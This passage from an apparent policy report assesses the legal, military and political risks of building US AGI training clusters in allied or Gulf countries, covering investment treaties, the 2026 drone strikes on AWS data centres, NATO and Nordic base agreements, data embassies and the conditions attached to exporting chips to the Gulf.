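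American companies would have trouble using this protection in the countries that matter here. The United States has no bilateral investment treaty with Britain, the Nordic countries, the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia. The NAFTA trade agreement used to provide equivalent protection in Canada. In 2008 Newfoundland took timber rights and hydroelectric assets from AbitibiBowater, an American-incorporated paper maker that was closing a mill there. The company brought a claim under NAFTA, and Canada settled in 2010 for 130 million Canadian dollars. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 does not allow new claims of this kind between the two countries. A developer might still gain protection by investing through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host, but Quinn Emanuel cautions that coverage depends on the treaty's wording and the claimant's nationality and structure.

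A company protected by a treaty can still wait a long time for compensation, and the amount is uncertain. In July 2026, Jingye began consultations under the treaty between Britain and China and described the compensation on offer as "virtually zero", according to Global Times' *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026). The British valuer must consider environmental and safety liabilities, according to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*, and these could reduce the payment further.

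Parliaments can also cancel a right to compensation after property has been seized or destroyed. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations in Burma to keep them from the advancing Japanese. Britain's highest court ruled in 1964 that the government owed the company compensation. The next year Parliament passed a law that cancelled the right to such compensation, including for claims already in progress.

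Even prompt and full compensation would replace only part of what a developer had lost. Tribunals normally award money rather than return the property, and they value a site at what a buyer would have paid for it. That amount would cover the chips and buildings, but not the months of delay during a race or the harm to the rest of the United States if a rival obtained the weights.

Compensation deters seizure somewhat by making it more expensive for the host. But it accounts for only $20 billion of the $200 billion in losses in the illustrative figures, so it is unlikely to deter a government that would accept the rest. Treaties and contracts are better suited to disputes over taxes, permits and the price of power, which are less dramatic and which data-centre owners are more likely to face.

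## When the host country is attacked

Another country's missiles could destroy a cluster even if the host government keeps every promise it makes to the owner. Brookings points out that no agreement between the host and the United States can remove this danger, because it depends on the host's location and enemies.

### The strikes of March 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Early on 1 March, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Shortly afterwards, another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. These were possibly the first wartime attacks aimed at data centres, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

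The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems ruined more equipment. One site reportedly lost 14 racks of servers outright (Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026)). The same number of Nvidia GB200 racks would hold about 1,000 chips, or 1 per cent of what OpenAI's Abilene site was running in December 2025. Even so, the outages disrupted banking and payments, and some lasted for months.

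To guard against accidents, Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones" far enough apart that a fire or power failure in one should not affect the others, and many customers keep copies of their work in two zones. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once and impaired one in Bahrain, which defeated backup plans confined to a single region (TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*).

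Recovery went badly. Later in March, drone activity again disrupted the Bahrain region, which had opened in 2019. On 30 April, during a ceasefire, Amazon said that repairs in the UAE would take several more months. On 15 September it gave up on restoring anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had by then resumed work in other regions and that Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment.

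Even with a copy of the weights elsewhere, an AI developer would find it harder to resume work than Amazon's customers did. Those customers needed ordinary servers, which Amazon had in other countries, but a developer that lost a gigawatt of AI chips would struggle to find another gigawatt to rent.

### Why a data centre becomes a target

Iran's state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran may have come up with this reason afterwards, particularly since the drone landed near the building rather than on it. But the reason is plausible, because the US military uses AWS to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude. The military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work.

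The laws of war permit an attack on a civilian building if it contributes effectively to military action, its loss would give the attacker a definite military advantage, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. A cluster that trains models for the Pentagon could meet this test in any country. A cluster close to producing AGI would be a tempting target whether or not the Pentagon used it.

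Iran's Revolutionary Guard also warned that the Middle East facilities of 18 American companies, including Microsoft and Google, would be "legitimate targets" (Semafor's *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming OpenAI's Stargate UAE as a potential target. The video included a map of the site, whose location had not been public. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

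If a cluster is built beside an air base, the base's air defences may also protect it. But the base is itself a target, and missiles aimed at its runways can miss and hit the cluster's electrical transformers.

### Plans to spread out the Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE began reviewing its plans soon after the first attacks. The original design put 5 gigawatts of data centres on one ten-square-mile campus. The government now seems likely to keep the first gigawatt there, with some added protection, and spread the rest across the country, according to six people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters in September (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)).

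The changes under discussion include drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling systems. Some halls might go underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. The UAE's mountains are in the north and north-east, closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or what the changes would cost.

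G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the project, said work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. This does not contradict Reuters' sources, who also expected the first phase to go ahead. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described a one-gigawatt cluster within a five-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, also said its plans for more than 6 gigawatts were on schedule despite the war (Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026)).

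Brookings doubts that hardening can reliably protect against sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. Putting the chips underground helps only partly, because the equipment that releases the cluster's heat into the air has to be on the surface, as do most of the power lines. Almost all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat, so a one-gigawatt cluster has to release nearly a gigawatt of heat.

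Spreading the sites out makes a total loss less likely without necessarily reducing the average loss. Suppose that an enemy has a 20 per cent chance of disabling any given site in a war. With one campus, there is a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. With five equal sites and independent attacks, the chance of losing all five is

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03 per cent,

but the expected loss is still a fifth of the total capacity, and the chance of losing at least one site rises to 67 per cent. The attacks would not really be independent, because one country would be launching all of them in the same war. Amazon's sites were in two countries, and Iran damaged three of them in a day.

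Dispersal also gives spies more places to steal the model's weights. If every site holds the current weights and a spy has an independent 2 per cent chance of copying them at each, using five sites instead of one raises the total chance of theft from 2 per cent to 9.6 per cent. A developer could avoid this by training at one site and using the others for less sensitive work, but then an attack on that one site would stop the training.

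### What the war adds to the cost

Ordinary commercial insurance usually excludes war, so owners have to buy separate cover. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of $100 million of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold to $5 million after the fighting began. Insurers also reduced the amount they would cover. Amazon reportedly gave its customers about $150 million in credits, a loss its insurance did not cover (Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*).

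Before any allowance for the war, the Carnegie model put a UAE site 3.5 per cent above an American one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also tried two war scenarios, which they call highly uncertain:

| | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay to construction** | 6 months | 1 year |
| **Rise in construction costs, excluding computers** | 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| **Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending** | 0.5 per cent | 1 per cent |
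| **Value compared with a US site** | 1.7 per cent lower | 7.8 per cent lower |

In the long war, the UAE falls to sixth place, behind countries including the United States, Finland, Canada and India. Delay accounts for only about half of the fall, since a year's delay reduces an American site's value by 5.5 per cent. Insurance and construction costs account for the rest.

The assumed insurance costs may be too low. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE is a $30 billion project, so a 1 per cent premium is $300 million a year. At the wartime price of $5 million per $100 million of cover, insuring its full value would cost $1.5 billion, if insurers would sell that much. Prices presumably fall when the fighting stops, but the owner of a site that must run for twelve years has to allow for another war.

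Even a 3.4 per cent chance of early, uninsured total loss would cancel the UAE site's commercial advantage over the American one. Few people who followed the events of 2026 would put the risk near Al Dhafra much lower than that.

### The Nordic countries, Britain and Canada

Iran's attack drones have a range of roughly 2,000 to 2,500 kilometres, too short to reach these countries. Russia is the country most likely to attack a cluster there, and it has far more missiles than Iran. Finland shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, and Google already runs a data centre at Hamina, less than 50 kilometres from the border.

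Air defence would not protect a Nordic or British cluster in a full-scale war. The UAE had some of the most modern missile defences of any small country, and drones still got through. Sweden's Patriot batteries and Norway's NASAMS systems would also have to protect air bases, ports and cities. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 proposed up to £1 billion for homeland air and missile defence because existing cover was limited.

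These countries rely mainly on deterrence, which has a good record so far. Since 2022, much of the West's military aid to Ukraine has passed through an airport at Rzeszów in Poland, well within range of Russian missiles. Russia has had a strong military reason to strike it but has not openly done so, presumably because Poland is in NATO.

Sabotage is much more likely than a missile strike, because the attacker can deny it. On Christmas Day 2024 the tanker *Eagle S*, carrying Russian oil, dragged its anchor across several data cables and the Estlink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia. The power cable took about six months to repair. A Helsinki court dismissed the case against the captain and two officers in October 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, and prosecutors never proved that Russia had ordered the damage. In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, for about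 four hours, and the head of Norway's security police later blamed Russia. Men working for Russia's Wagner Group burned down a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine.

None of these incidents would have done lasting harm to a well-designed cluster. Cutting one undersea cable would only slow the developer's access, and the Nordic countries and Britain have many cables. An attack on a nearby substation would be worse because large transformers take a long time to replace. But substations in the United States face the same risk. In 2013, gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, and were never caught.

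Canada is the safest of these hosts. Its data cables to the United States can run overland, and the two countries have operated a joint air-defence command, NORAD, since 1958. A cluster in southern Quebec would be about as hard to attack as one in upstate New York.

### Whether an attack would bring in NATO

NATO's mutual-defence clause, Article 5, would cover a missile strike on a Norwegian cluster whoever owned the building. The members have agreed that a cyberattack or a sabotage campaign could also be serious enough to trigger the article. They have invoked it only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

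NATO allies have responded cautiously to smaller attacks. When about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025, allied aircraft shot some down. Poland then asked for consultations under Article 4, which does not commit members to fight, and NATO sent more aircraft to its eastern members. If a substation outside a Finnish compute cluster caught fire and nobody could prove who was responsible, the response would probably be an investigation and extra patrols.

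That caution could matter more in a race to AGI. A government that feared permanent defeat might want to slow the leading American project without bombing the United States. Attacking a cluster abroad would be less dangerous, especially in the Gulf, where no treaty obliges the United States to respond. A developer that moved its main training run from Texas to Abu Dhabi would therefore lose some of the protection of being on American soil.

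### Resilience against the duty to defend

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a coalition of democracies would be more resilient than any one country building alone. The Gulf attacks partly support this. Amazon's customers recovered by moving to other regions, and two sites on different continents are much less likely to fail together than two in the same war zone. But a second site can only take over a job if it has enough free chips, so five fully occupied clusters would provide little backup for one another.

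The United States also takes on more to defend. Patriot batteries and their interceptors are scarce, and the interceptors take a long time to make. Money is less of a problem, because a battery costs roughly $1 billion, a small addition to a $30 billion cluster. Each interceptor costs about $4 million, however, while an Iranian Shahed drone costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000. Guns, jammers and cheap interceptor drones are more economical against Shaheds, but a site would still need something to stop ballistic missiles.

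Qatar, which hosts the largest American base in the region, shows how the United States could end up with a new defence commitment in the Gulf. After Israel bombed Doha in September 2025, Trump signed an order declaring that the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own security. The order is not a treaty, and a later president could revoke it. The UAE could reasonably ask for something similar once a large share of America's AI capacity stood beside Al Dhafra air base, and Washington would find it hard to refuse.

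## Status-of-forces agreements, base agreements and data embassies

The United States has kept troops, aircraft and intelligence equipment in allied countries since the 1940s, under treaties that limit what the host can do to them. Some of these treaties would help protect a training cluster, particularly against tampering at customs and a host ban on removing the chips. But governments wrote them for armed forces, so a company that built its own cluster in Norway or Britain would get almost no protection from them.

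### NATO's agreement of 1951

A status-of-forces agreement (SOFA) sets the legal position of one state's armed forces on another's territory. NATO's dates from June 1951 and applies in Britain, Canada and the Nordic countries. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement regarding the Status of Forces* (1955), the official British text, defines a "force" as members of the armed services in the host country on official duties. Accompanying civilians qualify only if an armed service employs them and they are not citizens or residents of the host country. An engineer working for an AI company or a cloud provider therefore has no status under the agreement, even inside a military base.

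Under the agreement, if an act is a crime in only one of the two countries, only that country can try it. If it is a crime in both, the American military has the first right to try it when the offence was solely against American security or property, or when the accused was on official duty. Otherwise, the host has the first right.

These rules do not allow American military courts to try local people who are not in the US forces. A Norwegian technician who copied model weights for China would face a Norwegian court. If the technician had copied them for Norway's intelligence service, Norwegian prosecutors would have little reason to bring a case.

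The agreement protects property less than people. Military units may police the premises they occupy. Official documents under seal are exempt from customs inspection, but equipment is not. Each member must seek whatever laws it "deems necessary" to protect the others' installations, property and records, so the host sets the standard of protection. The host's law governs the use of the buildings unless a contract provides otherwise.

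The NATO SOFA, published in full by the Government of Canada as *Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty*, does not make bases inviolable. An embassy is inviolable under the Vienna Convention of 1961, so the host's officials may not enter without permission, and the building and its contents are immune from search and requisition. NATO governments gave their joint military headquarters, but not ordinary bases, some similar protection by barring the seizure of headquarters property to enforce a court judgment. General international law also makes it hard for a court to seize another state's military property, but that immunity belongs to states and would not cover a company's chips.

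Any member can also leave the agreement with one year's notice. In a war to which the North Atlantic Treaty applies, a member can suspend any provision with 60 days' notice. This right might not apply in a war between the United States and China, because the treaty mainly covers attacks in Europe, North America and the North Atlantic. Members must settle disputes by negotiation, if necessary in NATO's council, and cannot take them to an outside court.

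### The Nordic defence agreements

A defence cooperation agreement is a bilateral treaty that adds to a SOFA, among other things by granting the use of named sites. The United States has signed one with each of the four largest Nordic countries since 2021:

| | In force since | Agreed sites |
|---|---|---|
| **Norway** | 2022 | 12 |
| **Sweden** | August 2024 | 17 |
| **Finland** | September 2024 | 15 |
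| **Denmark** | July 2025 | 3 |

The Swedish, Finnish and Danish site counts come from *Finland, Sweden and Denmark* (2023), a comparison by the Polish research institute OSW. Norway began with four sites. Its government agreed to eight more in February 2024, subject to parliament's consent (Norwegian Ministry of Defence, *Norway and USA agree on additional agreed facilities and areas*, 2024).

American and host forces normally share the sites, but a separate agreement can reserve part of a site for American forces, who then control who enters it. This is the most useful protection against spies, since the host's officers could no longer send in a technician or an inspector without American consent. But the agreements also require full respect for the host's sovereignty and laws, and their articles on access and security do not forbid the police to enter with a warrant. A host could therefore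 argue that its courts' orders still apply inside the American area.

**Ownership.** Any building that American forces put up becomes the host's property when it is finished, though they may use it for as long as they need it. The United States and its contractors keep ownership of movable equipment. If computers make up 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of a $30 billion cluster, the host would own buildings, power equipment and cooling worth roughly $6 billion to $9 billion, less the value of anything the United States could remove. When the Americans leave, the two governments must discuss the terms of return, including possible compensation for what the United States has built, but the host does not have to pay.

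American forces may store equipment at the sites and have an "unencumbered right to remove" it at any time. This right would be valuable if a host tried to bar the chips from leaving, but it covers equipment belonging to US forces. A contractor keeps ownership of its chips but does not clearly have the same right to take them home.

**Delivery.** In Norway and Sweden, customs officers must accept a certificate from American forces instead of inspecting what those forces import or export. Chips could reach the site in sealed crates, and circuit boards could be sent back to the United States for X-rays without customs opening the shipments. Host officials also need American consent to board or inspect vehicles, ships and aircraft operated by or exclusively for American forces. Under such rules, the National Security Agency would not have needed many of the precautions it took with its shipments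 to Moscow.

"Official US information" crosses the border without inspection if American forces mark and certify it, so a courier could carry model weights on a drive if the weights qualified. The term covers information owned by, controlled by or produced for the United States. The Government of Sweden's *Agreement on Defense Cooperation* expressly includes information that a contractor holds on behalf of the US government, as do the Finnish and Danish agreements. The Norwegian Government's *Supplementary Defense Cooperation Agreement* lacks those words, but its definition is probably broad enough to include such information. Norway has promised to protect official US information, as has Denmark in the Danish Ministry of Defence's *Agreement on Defense Cooperation* (2023). The security articles in the Swedish agreement and in Finlex's *Valtioneuvoston asetus puolustusyhteistyöstä* (2024),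 the official Finnish publication of the treaty, contain promises to protect people and stored equipment but do not mention information.

Under the US agreements with Norway and Sweden, a "US contractor" must have a contract or subcontract with the US Department of Defense and must not be incorporated in the host country. An American cloud company that operates through a Swedish subsidiary, as large companies usually do, would count as a Swedish contractor and lose some of the privileges, which are mostly exemptions from tax, visas and business licences. Norway and Sweden have each waived their first claim to try members of the US forces for crimes, though they can withdraw the waiver in particular cases. The waiver does not cover contractors' employees. Contractors also have no immunity from civil claims, and neither agreement exempts them from orders under the surveillance laws.

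American forces and contractors may buy electricity on terms at least as good as those of the host's own armed forces. Norway would break this promise if it cut off a cluster while supplying its own bases normally, but might not if it rationed everyone in a real shortage. The drafters presumably had hangars and barracks in mind rather than a one-gigawatt cluster, which would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 6 per cent of Norway's electricity consumption.

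The Norwegian and Swedish agreements have an initial term of ten years, ending in 2032 for Norway and 2034 for Sweden, after which either side can end them with one year's notice. If the parties disagree about what a clause means, their defence ministries discuss it first, then their governments. Both agreements forbid taking a dispute to any national or international court, so the United States could not obtain damages or a ruling that the host had breached the agreement.

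The agreements have worked normally so far. In March 2025, a Norwegian official said that Norway's pact with the United States was thriving despite tensions between Europe and the Trump administration, and the United States was going ahead with its investment in a Norwegian air base (Defense News' *F-35 air base upgrades take shape in Norway under bilateral pact* (2025)). In June, American and Swedish officers signed an infrastructure arrangement, the first of several planned to fill in the details of their countries' agreement (the Swedish Armed Forces' *An important milestone in the defense cooperation with the USA* (2025)). This is only weak evidence about whether such agreements would hold for AGI compute, because neither Norway nor Sweden has had a strong reason to break its agreement.

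### American sites in Britain and Canada

Britain has no published treaty as detailed as the Nordic ones. The US Air Force uses bases such as Lakenheath under the NATO agreement, Britain's Visiting Forces Act 1952 and other arrangements that are largely secret. The Ministry of Defence owns the land, and each base has a British commander with little control over what the Americans do. Winston Churchill and President Truman agreed in 1952 only that the use of the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision".

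Menwith Hill in Yorkshire resembles a data centre more closely than an air base does. The US National Security Agency intercepts and processes communications there, and staff from GCHQ, its British counterpart, work alongside the Americans. The site has operated for more than sixty years, through several changes of government and many protests. The two agencies share most of what they collect, so Britain has little reason to spy on the site and would lose a good deal by closing it. An AI developer that planned to keep its weights from the British government would not have this protection.

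The United States has no large base in Canada today, but it once had far stronger rights in Newfoundland. In 1941 Britain, which then ruled Newfoundland, granted the United States 99-year leases for bases there, with all the powers needed to use, operate and defend them. Canada inherited the leases when Newfoundland joined it in 1949, and soon negotiated limits on the Americans' legal powers. The United States closed the last of the bases in 1994, long before the leases were due to expire.

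A military cluster in either country would therefore need a new agreement. The governments could write one quickly, and judging by Britain's practice, much of it might be secret. Secrecy would suit an intelligence agency better than a company whose investors and insurers wanted to know what protection they had.

### Which clusters would qualify

None of these agreements covers a company's commercial cluster, which is the most likely case. The Pentagon has no contract for it, no agreement lists the site, and the staff work for private companies. The host's surveillance, police and requisition laws therefore apply, whatever the company's nationality.

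The second case is a company that trains models under a contract with the Pentagon. Under a Nordic agreement, the cluster would have to be on an agreed site, and AI training would have to be an agreed purpose. The treaties list purposes such as exercises, refuelling, storage and communications, but not computing. They also allow any other purpose that the two defence ministries accept, so the ministries might be able to approve a cluster without a new treaty, though a government would probably want parliament's support for something so large.

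In return, the company would have to accept limits on how it used its chips. In Norway and Sweden, US forces must require contractors to use anything they import under the agreement only for work under US forces' contracts, so a developer could not train a military model on imported chips and also rent them to commercial customers. If it trained its own commercial model there, the weights would probably not count as official US information, because the company would own them. Few companies would build a multibillion-dollar cluster on those terms unless the Pentagon paid for most of it.

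A US government AGI project fits best, but only if the armed forces run it. Civilians employed by the Department of Energy, which builds America's nuclear weapons, or by the CIA would not qualify as a force's civilian staff, because no armed service employs them. Those agencies would have to work through the Pentagon or negotiate their own agreement. The Nordic treaties would apply to the three cases as follows:

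| | Commercial cluster | Company under a defence contract | Project run by US forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covered?** | No | On an agreed site, for an agreed purpose | On an agreed site, for an agreed purpose |
| **Staff** | Host's law applies | Host's law applies, with tax and visa exemptions | US authorities try most crimes |
| **Weights** | No special protection | Protected in transit if the US government owns or controls them | Protected in transit as official US information |
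| **Chips** | No special protection | Company keeps ownership | US forces keep ownership and may remove them at any time |
| **New buildings** | Ownership depends on the lease | Belong to the host | Belong to the host |

Moving a cluster onto a base also gives the host new influence over how the cluster is used. A company that leases a building in Sweden does not need the government's approval for each model it trains. On a base, the two governments must agree on the cluster's purpose, and Sweden could refuse to extend that purpose to, say, choosing targets for air strikes. The host would be entitled to ask more about the work of a cluster with stronger legal protection.

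### How base rights have held up

France is the clearest example of an ally ending base rights altogether. In March 1966 President de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's military command and told the alliance to remove its headquarters and foreign troops from France by April 1967. The United States objected that France could not end some of the base agreements without American consent. France went ahead anyway, while remaining a party to the North Atlantic Treaty. American forces moved tens of thousands of people and hundreds of thousands of tons of supplies in about a year. They took their weapons but left behind airfields, pipelines and buildings.

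The Philippines, another ally, also gave the US about a year to withdraw. Its Senate rejected a new base treaty in September 1991, and the US Navy left its large base at Subic Bay by November 1992.

These departures were orderly, which makes seizure seem less likely. But a year's notice is much worse for a cluster than for an army. On the Carnegie estimates, a new American data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer that started building on the day of the notice would have to store its chips for about a year. A one-gigawatt site earning $2 billion a month could lose up to $24 billion in revenue over that year. A developer could avoid most of this loss by keeping a site with power ready at home, but then it would have less reason to build abroad.

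Turkey has used access to bases to pressure the United States. After Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, the US Congress embargoed arms sales to it. In July 1975 Turkey took control of the American installations on its territory and halted work at those that monitored Soviet missile tests. They reopened in 1978, after Congress lifted the embargo. Turkey could benefit from closing the sites without learning the secrets inside or leaving NATO.

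The US air base at Incirlik, also in Turkey, shows how quickly a host can cut the power. After part of the Turkish military attempted a coup on the night of 15 July 2016, the authorities closed the airspace and cut off the base's electricity. They also arrested its Turkish commander, whom they accused of helping the plotters. American aircraft resumed their missions against Islamic State within days, but the base ran on generators for about a week. It reportedly held around 50 American nuclear bombs at the time. There is no sign that Turkey tried to take them, and the power cut seems to have been a response to the plotters more than to the Americans.

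Generators can keep an air base going for a week far more easily than a cluster. At about a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a one-gigawatt cluster would burn

24,000,000 kWh × 0.25 = 6 million litres

a day, or roughly 170 tanker trucks, all of which the host could stop at the gate. A developer could keep enough fuel to save its work and protect the stored weights, but could not keep training for long.

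An American base can survive a complete break with its host country if the United States is prepared to supply and defend it. The lease on Guantánamo Bay in Cuba gives the United States "complete jurisdiction and control" and lasts until both sides agree to end it or the Americans leave. When Cuba cut off the base's water in February 1964, the navy brought in water by ship and then built a desalination plant. It has now stayed for six decades against the Cuban government's wishes. Canada or Norway would not sign such a lease today, and if the United States had to station troops to defend a cluster against its host, it would have been better off building the cluster at home.

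### Spain's refusal in 2026

Spain showed during the war with Iran that an ally can block one use of its bases without ending the base agreement. *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) reports that Spain did not let the United States use Morón, an air base near Seville, for long-range bomber missions against Iran. On 30 March, El Día's *España cierra su espacio aéreo a aviones de EE.UU* (2026) reported that Spain had also closed its airspace to American flights taking part in the operation.

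The penalty for Spain was mild. Libertad Digital's *EEUU sigue "decepcionado" con España por el gasto en Defensa* (2026) reported that in July Washington was still "disappointed" over Spain's defence spending and its veto on the use of Morón and the naval base at Rota. American officials proposed giving the allies that raised their defence spending most priority in military contracts and political access. By late August the United States was nevertheless investing in more room for B-52 bombers at Morón.

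This episode supports both sides of the argument about allied hosting. Spain left American property alone, and the two governments kept working together. But the United States lost the use of a base in the kind of emergency it keeps overseas bases for, and it did not punish Spain enough to deter another host from doing the same. If an American cluster in Europe were helping to plan a war that the host opposed, the host government might face strong domestic pressure to stop the work.

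### Pine Gap

A closer model for a government AGI project is Pine Gap, a secret satellite ground station near Alice Springs in central Australia. Australia and the United States signed the agreement for it in December 1966. Its antennas control American spy satellites and receive what they collect, including communications and signals from missile tests. Australia provides the land and makes unauthorised entry a crime. Hundreds of people work at the site, and about half are Australian.

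Australians work alongside Americans in the site's operations, an Australian serves as deputy chief, and Australia receives much of the intelligence. Each country keeps a room for its own codes that the other's staff may not enter. Australian ministers describe the arrangement as one of "full knowledge and concurrence", meaning that Australia understands what the site does and agrees to it. Critics doubt that ministers can know or approve everything, particularly when the intelligence helps American forces choose targets.

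Pine Gap has operated for more than half a century, but its future was less certain in its early years. After nine years, either government could end the agreement with a year's notice. The first opportunity came in December 1975, and Prime Minister Gough Whitlam had said that he did not favour extending the agreements for foreign bases. Australia's governor-general dismissed him that November over a budget crisis, and the next government renewed the agreement. Even a year's notice can leave a site dependent on the next election.

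A cluster run this way would give the host a strong reason to protect it. A government that shares the results has less to gain from a seizure, and Australian staff would notice an improper order from their own government. But the host's staff would work within reach of the weights, so the host would have less reason to steal partly because it would already have access to much of what it could take. A separate room for codes would protect the encryption keys, but probably not the methods that colleagues saw in use every day.

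The United States also had a better reason to share Pine Gap than it would have to share a cluster. The station had to be where it could communicate with satellites over Asia, and its remote site kept Soviet ships from eavesdropping on the signals. A training cluster can be built anywhere with enough power. Sharing a cluster would make more sense if the AGI project already belonged to a group of allies, like the coalition Aschenbrenner proposed.

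### Data embassies

The civilian alternative is a data embassy, which is a data centre, or part of one, to which the host grants immunities so that another state's law governs the data in it. Estonia invented the idea because it runs most public services online and fears losing its records in a cyberattack or a Russian invasion. Its agreement with Luxembourg, which the two prime ministers signed in June 2017, lets it keep copies of important state databases in a data centre owned by Luxembourg's government.

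Estonia rented space for its servers in a data centre in Luxembourg because its embassy's basement would have lacked the necessary power and security. It was unclear whether the Vienna Convention would protect this space, because the convention deals with premises that a diplomatic mission uses for its work. The 2017 agreement therefore gives the space its own protection. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and the data and equipment are immune from search, requisition and seizure by a court.

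The NATO agreement and the Nordic treaties lack these promises, which deal directly with legal compulsion and requisition. Luxembourg gave up very little by making them, because it has no use for copies of Estonia's land register and the servers take up a small part of one building. An AGI cluster would be far more tempting to a host government, and might need as much power as a large city.

The agreement also protects only the Estonian state's own data and systems. An Estonian company with servers in the same data center could not claim the same immunity. A similar US agreement would cover a cluster that the American government used for its own work, but not one that belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic.

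Saudi Arabia has proposed something much broader. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation, with three kinds of hub:

| | Who uses it | Whose law applies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private hub** | A foreign government, for its own data and services | The foreign government's | A treaty with Saudi Arabia, which also grants immunities |
| **Extended hub** | An operator that the foreign government has approved, and its customers | The foreign government's | A treaty with Saudi Arabia and an agreement with the operator |
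| **Virtual hub** | Customers of a service provider in Saudi Arabia | That of a foreign state on an approved list, for the customers' content | Saudi approval of the provider |

A private hub is close to the Estonian model. The extended and virtual hubs could also cover a foreign company's training cluster, which makes the draft unusual. In an extended hub, an American cloud company could serve an AI developer under American law if the United States had signed a treaty. In a virtual hub, the developer's weights and training data could count as customer content, and an American court could issue orders about them with help from Saudi courts. Bahrain passed a similar but narrower law in 2018 to attract foreign customers to its cloud data centres.

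The draft would therefore give a developer more legal protection in Saudi Arabia than it could get from any published arrangement in Britain, Canada or the Nordic countries. That protection might not hold, because the king can change a Saudi law by decree, and a company would have to enforce its rights in courts that rarely rule against the state on national security. A treaty would make such a change more embarrassing, but the draft does not require one for a virtual hub. The Gulf agreements of 2025 instead rely mainly on conditions that the United States attaches to its chips.

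The World Economic Forum has promoted data embassies in a white paper as a way for countries to use AI infrastructure abroad without giving up control of their data. Most of the interest comes from governments that would store data abroad, such as those of small states that cannot afford a large data centre. They want to keep citizens' records out of reach of foreign courts and cloud companies. The United States would use the same legal device for a different purpose, to protect its technological lead from the host country, which supplies the electricity.

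Immunity from legal orders would not prevent spying. The American embassy in Moscow was bugged despite having such immunity. Changing whose law governs the data also would not prevent power cuts or Iranian drone attacks.

A treaty written for a training cluster could combine the best parts of existing treaties: Estonia's immunity from search and requisition, the Nordic rules on unopened deliveries and the right to remove equipment, and a guaranteed share of the power supply. It would also need a notice period of at least two or three years, so the owner could build a replacement before leaving. A host government would find the power guarantee hardest to accept, since in a cold winter it might have to keep a foreign cluster running while rationing electricity to its own voters.

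## The conditions attached to the Gulf data-centre deals

An American company can ship AI chips to a data centre in Finland or Britain without government permission, but it has generally needed an export licence to ship them to the Gulf since October 2023. That month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, widened its chip rules to cover about 45 countries. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain among them. A licence can carry conditions on who uses the chips, how the owner guards them and what the owner must report, so the United States has attached more security conditions to AI chips in the Gulf than to those in treaty allies.

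The American officials who set these conditions worried mainly about China. G42, the Emirati company building the Abu Dhabi campus, had used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

### Microsoft's contract with G42

The first conditions came from a private company, Microsoft. In April 2024 it announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, which removed its Huawei equipment as part of the deal, according to The Next Web. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a contract between the companies, drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed reviews Microsoft's plans to invest* lists the agreement's subjects as cybersecurity, data protection, export controls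 and responsible AI. The UAE's embassy in Washington describes the agreement's standards as binding, but the companies have not published the text.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters in May 2024 that if G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts. Microsoft was also considering a "vault within a vault", a separate area for AI chips and model weights with tighter limits on entry, because it could not yet keep the weights encrypted while a chip was using them.

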